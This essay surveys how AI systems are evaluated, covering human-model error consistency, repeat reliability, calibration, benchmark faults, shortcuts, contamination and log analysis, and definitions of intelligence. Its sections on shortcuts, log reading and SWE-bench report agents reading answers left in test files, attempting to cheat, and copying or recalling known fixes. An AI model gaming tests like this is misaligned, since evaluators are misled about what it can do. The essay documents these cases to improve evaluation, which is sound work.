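Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency to test whether machines recognise objects the way people do. They compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image recognisers of the time. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Because ordinary photographs were easy and produced few errors, most of the tests used silhouettes, line drawings, or pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

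The networks' mistakes were more alike than people's, even when the networks had very different designs. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, the average κ between two people was 0.331. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, was then the leading model on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain. On these pictures, its κ was 0.711 with ResNet-50, a standard network, but 0.066 with people, about the same as ResNet-50's 0.068.

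Klein and colleagues later checked how reliable such comparisons are. They point out that people are closer to one another in accuracy than they are to the networks, so κ can reach higher values between people than between people and networks. They reanalysed a larger study of 52 networks and found that the gap between people and machines was reliable but most differences between networks were not. On Brain-Score's measure of similarity to human errors, any of the top ten networks might really have ranked second.

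Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, propose scoring accuracy, errors and response times together. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a language model thinks like a person. One part of it, the performance match, is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** is 1 / (1 + |d|), where d is the average difference between the system's accuracy and people's.
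- **Errors** is the share of benchmarks on which the system reproduces typical human errors.
- **Response time** is 1 / (1 + r), where r is the difference between the system's time and the human time, divided by the human time.

The average tester solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A system that solves 90% and one that solves 30% would both get 1/1.3, or 0.77, for accuracy, because each is 30 percentage points from that average. Da Pelo and colleagues intend this because they want to measure resemblance to people rather than success.

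The formulas also have odder effects. Differences in accuracy can cancel out, so a system that is 40 points better than people on one benchmark and 40 points worse on another gets a perfect score of 1. The response-time formula penalizes being slower than people more than being faster. An instant answer scores 0.5, while one that takes eleven times as long as a person's scores 0.09. The formulas count each benchmark's error pattern as either human-like or not, which is much cruder than κ.

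Da Pelo and colleagues applied the framework to Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on over ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. They used the two-step task, a game in which a player makes two choices in a row and the chances of a reward slowly change. The best strategy is to plan ahead using the odds that each first choice leads to a particular second stage. People vary in how much they plan this way and how much they repeat whatever earned a reward last time.

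Centaur reproduced that variation, so it received full marks for errors. Its accuracy score, which here compares how well Centaur and a psychological model predict people's choices, was 0.93. Together, the two scores gave a performance match of about 0.96. This measure left out response times. Centaur's developers had shown that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it, but Da Pelo and colleagues object that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities as the choices and contains no separate information about time.

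Even so, Centaur's overall score for cognitive plausibility was only 0.42. Half of that score depends on whether the system contains the mechanisms that theories of human learning describe. Centaur met one of four requirements, the ability to keep information in memory between the two choices. It didn't meet the others, such as updating its weights after each reward. Centaur would have looked almost human if judged only by its errors. Its score was low because of how it works, though the exact figure depends on which requirements are chosen and how much each one counts.

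A test by Da Pelo and colleagues also supports this caution. They gave ordinary language models information about the game's rewards, without any training on human decisions, and measured how well the models predicted people's choices. The best of these models scored 0.54 and Centaur scored 0.51, on a scale where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. The two figures come from different estimation methods, so the gap is only approximate. Still, systems trained quite differently can evidently come close to the same human pattern.

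Whether human-like errors should count in a system's favour depends on its purpose. They are a merit in a model of the human mind, because a psychologist wants it to go wrong where people do. In a tool they are at best partly useful, because a person checking the work can more easily guess where the mistakes will be but is also more likely to make the same ones and miss them. Goel and colleagues found something similar between models. A stronger model trained on data labelled by a weaker one improved more if the two had made different mistakes.

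A benchmark of ability should use a separate figure to report how closely a system's mistakes match people's. If this counted toward the score, a system could raise its score by failing puzzles it can solve.

### The same system on a repeat

Systems with the same accuracy can behave differently when an evaluator repeats the test. One system might solve the same 80 of 100 tasks every time, while another might have an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. Both average 80%, but the first solves 80% of tasks four times in a row and the second solves only about 41% (0.8⁴).

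Pass^k is the share of tasks that a system solves on all of k attempts, whereas pass@k requires only one success. The four arithmetic problems from the first section, A to D, had 5, 3, 2 and 1 right answers in five attempts, which gave a pass@1 of 55% and a pass@2 of 75%. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts at each problem, both answers are right in ten pairs for A, three for B, one for C and none for D. Pass^2 is the average of these shares, 35%.

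Rabanser and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), borrow a broader idea of reliability from engineering fields in which failures can kill people. They divide it into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under identical conditions
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when conditions change
- **Predictability:** whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
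- **Safety:** how bad the consequences are when it does fail

Nadgir and colleagues used this framework on CORE-Bench, running five OpenAI models five more times each in the Codex CLI harness. They measured outcome consistency by how often repeated runs of a task had the same result, so a task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in its results and in the number of tokens it used.

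Some of the relationship between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. Two independent runs with an equal chance of success on every task will agree on 68% of tasks at 80% accuracy, but on 87% at 93% accuracy. To separate consistency from accuracy, an evaluator can calculate κ between two runs of the same system. This κ is also a reasonable upper limit for comparisons with other systems, since a model is unlikely to resemble another model more than it resembles itself. Brain-Score similarly divides each network's κ with people by the κ between people.

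### Confidence

An unpredictable failure is less of a problem if the system warns the user that its answer may be wrong. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated system that reports 70% confidence on each of 100 tasks should solve about 70 of them. Discrimination is whether the system's stated confidence is higher on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. A system that reports 90% confidence on every task and solves 90% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

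After each CORE-Bench run, Nadgir and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was. The agents' confidence averaged 32.1%, but they succeeded 93% of the time. None of them appeared to do better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. On hard expert questions, by contrast, models have often given wrong answers with great confidence.

The agents were less confident after runs with more failed commands, but the number of failed commands had no relationship with success. An agent that hits several errors while installing software can fix them and still reproduce the result. The agents apparently based their confidence on how smoothly the work had gone.

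### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on tasks that most people find easy. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each consisting of four closely related versions of a task. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models.

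The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% under the strict measure, which gives credit for a family of related question versions only if the model is consistently right across those versions and repeated attempts. They scored 100% under the lenient measure, which requires only one success. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

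The 2% to 4% of wrong answers explain much of the fall to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict score is still useful because it shows how an error rate that seems negligible affects someone who relies on the model every day.

Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap as the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. The lenient score of 100% partly supports this, since the best models solved a task from every family at least once. But a model that can't count mugs properly may still guess the right number in several tries when the number is small. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text, so these errors look more like a weakness in perception than carelessness.

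Models probably do better on simple everyday tasks than the 86% suggests, because the benchmark excludes easy questions that models always answer correctly. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to people. This selection makes the benchmark good for comparing models, but less good for estimating how often any of them will make embarrassing mistakes in ordinary use.

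### Scores near 100%

Comparing systems by their failures becomes useless when they have very few. If two systems each solve 98 of 100 tasks, κ is about −0.02 when their two failures are different, 0.49 when they share one, and 1 when they share both. A single shared failure can therefore make unrelated systems look similar. ARC-AGI-1 has reached this stage, with ten systems scoring 98.5%.

The last failures are also more likely to come from errors in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the original 45-task version of CORE-Bench, including wrong answer keys and tasks that nobody could solve. Every good system fails such a task, and if the answer key is wrong, they may all give the same answer and have it marked wrong. These errors hardly affect κ at 60% accuracy, but at 98% they can account for all of the agreement.

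Repeated runs remain informative for longer than single attempts. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam were within about 2 points of one another on single attempts, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Evaluators can also add repeats as systems improve. Success rates of 98% and 99.5% are hard to tell apart on 100 tasks, but the corresponding chances of succeeding 20 times in a row are 67% and 90%. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks, so evaluators will probably need more repeats to find the remaining failures.

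## Correct answers reached by unintended routes

A system that scores 98% on 100 tasks leaves only two failures to study. Its 98 successes are also worth studying, because the score doesn't show how many of them came from the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to test.

A shortcut is a way to the right answer that doesn't use that ability. Suppose a puzzle's rule is "keep only the largest object", and the largest object happens to be blue in every demonstration and in the test grid. A system could score a point in any of these ways:

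| Route | What the system does | Would it work if the largest object were red? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended rule | Finds the largest object and keeps it | Yes |
| Unexpected but valid method | Deletes the smallest object again and again until one is left | Yes |
| Shortcut | Keeps the blue object | No |
| Contamination | Recalls this puzzle's answer from its training data | No |
| Grading fault | Submits a wrong grid that matches a mistake in the answer key | No |

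Contamination concerns a model's training data rather than its method, so a contaminated model may still work a puzzle out properly. An agent that finds the answer in a file left in the test environment has taken a shortcut without any contamination. A grading fault is a mistake in the test itself, and it can also cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

### Asking for the rule

In a study that first appeared in 2025 and has since been revised, Beger and colleagues asked AI models for their rules as well as their grids. They used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in the ARC format that is meant to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, explain that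 ConceptARC varies each concept many times because solving a single ARC puzzle doesn't show that a system has understood the concept behind it. When they tested GPT-4V, they counted a right grid as a success even if the model had stated a wrong rule, and the newer study examines those cases.

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as rows of digits or as images, and had one attempt at each task. The team then sorted their rules by hand:

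- **Correct and intended:** the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- **Correct but unintended:** the rule fits the demonstrations through some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

Classifying the rules took some judgement. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average (κ = 0.70).

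These are the results for text, with the models at medium reasoning effort and able to run Python. The last four columns divide up the right grids only:

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
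| People (shown images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all tasks that a model solved while stating the intended rule, which is 55% for o3 and 44% for each of the other models. Gemini's 5-point lead over Claude in accuracy disappears on this measure.

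More reasoning didn't make o3's rules more humanlike. Without Python, going from low to medium effort raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%, or 42 more correct grids, but the number of correct grids with an intended rule rose by only about 16. Each setting had a single run, so this is only weak evidence that a rising score can partly reflect better shortcuts.

On images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models identified the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 23.5% against 5.8%. When o3 stated the intended rule for an image, its grid was wrong about half the time, compared with about 4% of the time on text. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so a low score on images is weaker evidence of poor abstract reasoning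 than it seems.

### The colour in the middle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A human participant wrote roughly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

In an invented row with the colour codes 4, 6, 9, each number occurs once, so Claude's rule picks the second smallest, 6, which is also in the middle. If the row is 6, 4, 9, the middle is 4, but Claude's rule still gives 6. The codes are arbitrary labels, so their numerical order has no bearing on which colour is in the middle. Claude's rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer, as did a very similar rule from Gemini. o3 gave the intended rule.

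Other unintended rules did not involve numbers. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the least of the rectangle around it. This presumably worked because the shapes above hid part of the bottom one. The rule would have given correct answers on all the puzzle's test grids, so adding more of them would not have exposed it. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3's rule ignored orientation. Only two outputs looked plausible, so a rule like that would be right about half the time.

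### How far to trust a stated rule

A model might produce a grid in one way and then write a rule that fits it. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it. With text inputs, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude.

When the grid is right, a match between it and the stated rule is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. For the row 4, 6, 9, "the middle colour" and "the second smallest number" both describe the answer 6, so a match can't show which rule the model used. Wrong grids are more informative, because if a model states an odd rule and its grid has exactly the errors that rule would produce, it probably used that rule or something equivalent. The check included wrong grids, which makes it more convincing, but it can't rule out that a model sometimes took a shortcut and then stated the human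 rule because it had read many human explanations. In that case, 27% would be too low.

The figure could also be too high, because "unintended" includes some methods that aren't shortcuts. For one "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule identified outside areas by checking whether empty cells connected to the edge of the grid. The team lists this rule as unintended, as a substitute for containment. But a programmer might well define "outside" that way, and the definition would work on many new grids.

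The rules also vary between runs. When the team ran 48 of the tasks three times, the models' overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tasks. The results therefore describe how often o3 takes an unintended route, but they don't establish how it solves any particular puzzle.

The human data are less complete. They come from an earlier experiment that collected rules only for correct grids, and 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these unclassified rules raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended, the share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, since 91% of the classifiable rules were intended, but the true share could be well above 7%.

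People also saw pictures while the models read digits, and people given digits might spot numerical patterns too, but nobody has tested this. The image results suggest that the difference in format isn't the whole explanation, since 30% of the correct grids o3 produced from images also came with unintended or incorrect rules. However, o3 could have used Python to turn the images into numbers.

All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems that now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Those systems' accuracy doesn't show whether they reach correct answers by the intended route.

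### Reading the logs

An agent that repairs software or reproduces a paper has no single rule to state, but it leaves a log of what it did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. A person can read the logs, but some evaluations now use 100 million tokens or more per task, so evaluators increasingly give the logs to a language model with a rubric, a written set of conditions for deciding whether something happened.

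Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question and reading examples to turn it into precise conditions. The evaluator then compares the model's labels with human ones on logs that were not used to write the rubric, and counts the behaviour separately in successes and failures. If an agent tries to cheat on 30 tasks and fails 29 of them, cheating has hardly inflated its score.

Nadgir and colleagues asked whether answers the grader had marked wrong were reasonable, and whether the agent had skipped a step or done one incorrectly when its answer was marked right. For every task, they also asked whether the agent could have read the answer in an existing file, which helped them find 20 CORE-Bench tasks with shortcuts.

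Logs can also reveal faults that lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents had evidently almost never solved the faulty tasks that consistently. Some of the increase was to be expected, because the team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, but it then checked each one by hand. On the same family of tests, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that an official agent's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. The team discovered this leak only after evaluating the agent.

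How well do models read logs? Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared two models with human graders. "Caught" is the share of problems confirmed by people that the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound logs that it flagged:

| Problem | GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4 false alarms | Sonnet 4.6 caught | Sonnet 4.6 false alarms |
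| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer available to the agent | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Suppose the answer was available to the agent in 100 of 1,000 logs. GPT-5.4 would flag 70 of those and 144 of the other 900, so about two thirds of its flags would be false. A person would need to check only the 214 flagged logs instead of all 1,000, but would miss the other 30 problems. Many of these estimates are very uncertain because confirmed problems were rare.

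The models raised some false alarms because they lacked context about a benchmark's purpose. They reported missing software in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing it is part of the task. They also flagged nearly every log from CVE-Bench, a hacking test in which agents are supposed to look for restricted information.

Even a perfect reader can't find problems that the log doesn't record, such as a bug in the scoring program or the model's unstated use of a memorized answer. Nadgir and colleagues add that evaluators must specify which behaviour to look for, and that some problems appear only in certain runs. Human graders also miss problems, especially in long logs full of code.

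An evaluator who finds no problems in a sample can still put a limit on how common they are. If 5% of logs contain a problem and a reader catches 80% of problems, the reader has a 4% chance of finding one in any given log and about a 5% chance (0.96^75) of finding none in 75 logs. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend at least 75 logs for human readers, and about 120 for a model that catches only half the problems.

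### Signs of earlier exposure

Logs occasionally show a model using information that the test didn't provide. In one CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without searching for it. The key was publicly known, and an experienced attacker might have remembered it too. Neither the human grader nor the two models could decide whether using it was a violation.

In ARC Prize's 2025 test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour coding without being told it. The model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as the benchmark does, which is good evidence that it had trained on ARC material. It could have learned the colours from the public tasks, so this isn't evidence that it had seen the hidden ones. ARC Prize does believe that models have overfitted to the hidden tasks through similar public ones, but it couldn't tell whether this was accidental or deliberate.

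Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such familiarity. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 2 became "&" and 3 became "@", and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were the same, so the scores depended partly on the usual digits. The team attributes the drop to overfitting from training on ARC tasks, which is plausible. But a model that had never seen ARC might also do better with digits, because 0 suggests an empty cell. The experiment, which the team calls preliminary, included no comparison that could distinguish the two explanations.

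### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and its change must pass hidden tests. For over a year it was a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting it and advised others to do the same.

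One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required either a particular detail, such as a function name, or an extra feature that the description didn't mention. o3 struggled with the tasks in this sample, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If they can't be solved without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could honestly reach is about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

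The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A test that demands an unstated detail therefore gives an advantage to a model that remembers the original fix. The 31 tasks make up 6 points of the score, though some of the solutions may have been good guesses.

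To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Other models judged how much those models' answers revealed and whether GPT-5 had given too much away. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to reproduce the fix, including the line numbers. This proves that the models had seen the material, but not that they used it when taking the test, and it doesn't show how many points it added to their scores.

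Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often judged the main fault to be tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

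A fix can also pass sound tests without being good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed AI-written fixes. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the result, maintainers would reject half of the fixes that passed.

### Is an unintended rule that works a defect?

A benchmark is supposed to predict how a system will behave elsewhere, so what matters is whether the system's success would survive a small change in the task or the harness. Kirgis and colleagues use "a win is a win" for the view that designers have no business objecting to how a system gets the right answer, and they argue that this view confuses testing a system with using it.

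In the ConceptARC results, unintended rules that fitted the demonstrations led to the correct test grid only a little over half the time. With text inputs and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 275 tasks, and 96% of its grids for those tasks were right. For about 137 other tasks, it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, and only 55% of those grids were right. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Part of the difference is due to difficulty, because unintended rules were more common for some of the hardest concepts, such as stacked shapes.

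The objection holds in some cases. If a computer has checked a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter where the idea came from. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that unhumanlike patterns can be an advantage in science, for example in work on proteins. The purpose of the task matters too. An agent that reads a graph's labels from the plotting code helps someone who only wants the labels, but not someone who wants to know whether the code still runs.

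An evaluator testing a general ability can change the detail that a suspicious rule depends on. Claude's rule for the middle colour fails when the colour codes change places. Gemini's test for "outside" doesn't use the codes' order, and it would deserve full credit if it also worked on new shapes.

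## Which measures matter, and to whom

A company that wants the labels from a graph and a psychologist who studies abstraction can disagree about whether a shortcut is a defect without either being wrong, because they use the score for different purposes. Many disputes over measures are like this. Writers on evaluation defend at least five positions, and each depends on premises that a critic can accept or reject separately.

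### The result is what counts

Someone who says that "a win is a win" can argue as follows:

1. People use an AI system for its outputs.
2. Two systems that would give the same outputs in every situation are equally useful in every situation.
3. So if the outputs are the same, it doesn't matter how each system produces them.

Some philosophers have held a stronger view, that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against this view by imagining a machine. Its programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which at least one side makes sense throughout. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A,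 B and C. It can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own intelligence.

One objection is that the machine couldn't exist. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, the list would have 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to cover imaginable cases too.

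McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a better defence of the results view. He points out that programmers need not think up the table's replies. If scientists ever build a computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that behaves the same way. Anyone who credits the model with mental states should then credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott also discusses the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who think that a table too big to exist is no threat to a real-world test.

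That last reply works for an hour of free conversation, but not for a benchmark. A lookup table for 120 fixed puzzles needs only about 120 entries, and ARC Prize's replay program, which scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, was much like such a table. Premise 2 is about every situation and a benchmark covers only a few hundred, so equal scores can't establish that two systems would do equally well elsewhere. The argument holds for someone who can check each output before using it, but it doesn't support predictions about the next task.

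### Efficiency at acquiring new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wants a measure that stored answers can't satisfy. His argument has four steps:

1. A developer can "buy" skill at any known task by building in knowledge or adding training data.
2. Skill bought in this way may not carry over to other tasks.
3. Intelligence is what lets a system handle tasks that its developers did not prepare it for.
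4. So a measure of intelligence should look at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and allow for the knowledge and practice it already had.

To illustrate premise 2, he describes a program that stores situations along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it can master any video game, but more data never makes it better at generalising beyond what it has stored.

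His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of it opening to the public, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a scope of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. These terms have particular meanings:

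| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Skill | The average result that a finished program would get over all possible tests of a task |
| Scope | The range of tasks that the measure covers |
| Priors | What the system knows before it starts to learn the task |
| Experience | The practice it gets |
| Generalisation difficulty | How far the test goes beyond the situations in practice, and beyond what the developers planned for |

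Suppose two systems with the same priors both reach 90% on an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. They have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently. If the game closely resembled one that both already knew, both would deserve less credit for reaching 90%.

Chollet also distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces. If a system studies an ARC puzzle's demonstrations and writes a program that solves the puzzle, the program has the skill, but only the system that wrote it can be intelligent. For a fair comparison with people, he would have tests rely only on knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His tests exclude language and learned symbols such as arrows.

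ARC-AGI-3 applies part of this definition. ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience of a game a player needed. Before the launch, it expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure. But GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort in its provider's harness, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

Critics can fairly object that the action count leaves out Astra's prior knowledge. Outsiders don't know how much similar material was in its training data, so they can't calculate efficiency as Chollet defines it. Keeping the games hidden partly addresses this, because developers can't prepare for a particular game they haven't seen, but they can still prepare for games of that kind. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

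*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as efficient learning. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. Chollet had already acknowledged that other definitions may be valid, and he offers his as one that researchers can act on.

He also concedes, more importantly for benchmarks, that performance on a task is the right measure if and only if that task is all anyone wants from the system. A buyer who needs a system for one fixed task can therefore accept his whole argument and still choose by accuracy.

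Block had considered a proposal to add a different efficiency requirement to the definition of intelligence, that a system must produce its sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. He answers that this concedes his main point, because the definition then depends on how the system works inside. He also thinks the requirement may be too strict, since human brains might only postpone exponential growth for long enough to get by. Chollet's definition avoids the second problem because it counts practice, not search steps. It still depends on how a system acquired its skill, which is a similar concession to Block's main point.

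### Separating competence from performance

Many cognitive scientists would change the test before they changed the measure:

1. A system that has an ability can fail a test for reasons unrelated to that ability.
2. A system that lacks the ability can pass by another route.
3. People and machines face different obstacles and have different routes open to them.
4. So a difference in scores is evidence of a difference in ability only if the test controls for those obstacles and routes.

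Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the first premise from research on infants. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support. Tests that allow for physical limits can also confirm a difference between species. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

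Firestone recommends putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on people, and adapting the task to each. For instance, image recognisers often have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people name things freely, so an evaluator could give people the same list.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also draws on methods from research on children and animals. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes the psychologist Michael Frank, who calls children another kind of alien intelligence that his field has studied for years. In her keynote *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, she suggested that neglecting these methods may partly explain why systems with high scores still fail in unhumanlike ways on real tasks. Ivanova (2023) gives practical advice on such tests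 in *Running cognitive evaluations on large language models*, and Georgia Tech notes that her later journal article covers 14 considerations.

Testing people and language models under different conditions can reverse which of them scores higher. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had attempted.

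The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes his view that their behaviour "directly reflects their competence", which would make any failure a failure of competence. The paper suggests that the two could still differ, because a model assigns a probability to any string of words, and those probabilities may contain information that its answers to a prompt don't show.

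Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf summarise, tested this with pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better English, and separately checked which one the models gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, so some models had apparently learned the grammar without being able to answer questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from tests of whether a model can follow a person's mistaken belief.

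More worryingly, a defender of a model can always blame a failure on some obstacle. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool.

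Millière and Rathkopf suggest judging such excuses by whether the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. If it does, the obstacle is separate from the ability. Researchers may have to look inside the model to find out, which they can't do with most commercial systems. An easier check is to give the model the help it lacked. If it solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a tool for counting, the excuse was valid.

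### Whether people should be the standard

Premise 2 has its own problem, because "another route" may just mean one that people don't take. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any difference from human methods as a sign that a system's solution won't generalise. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this bias with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal to recognise human-like abilities in other animals.

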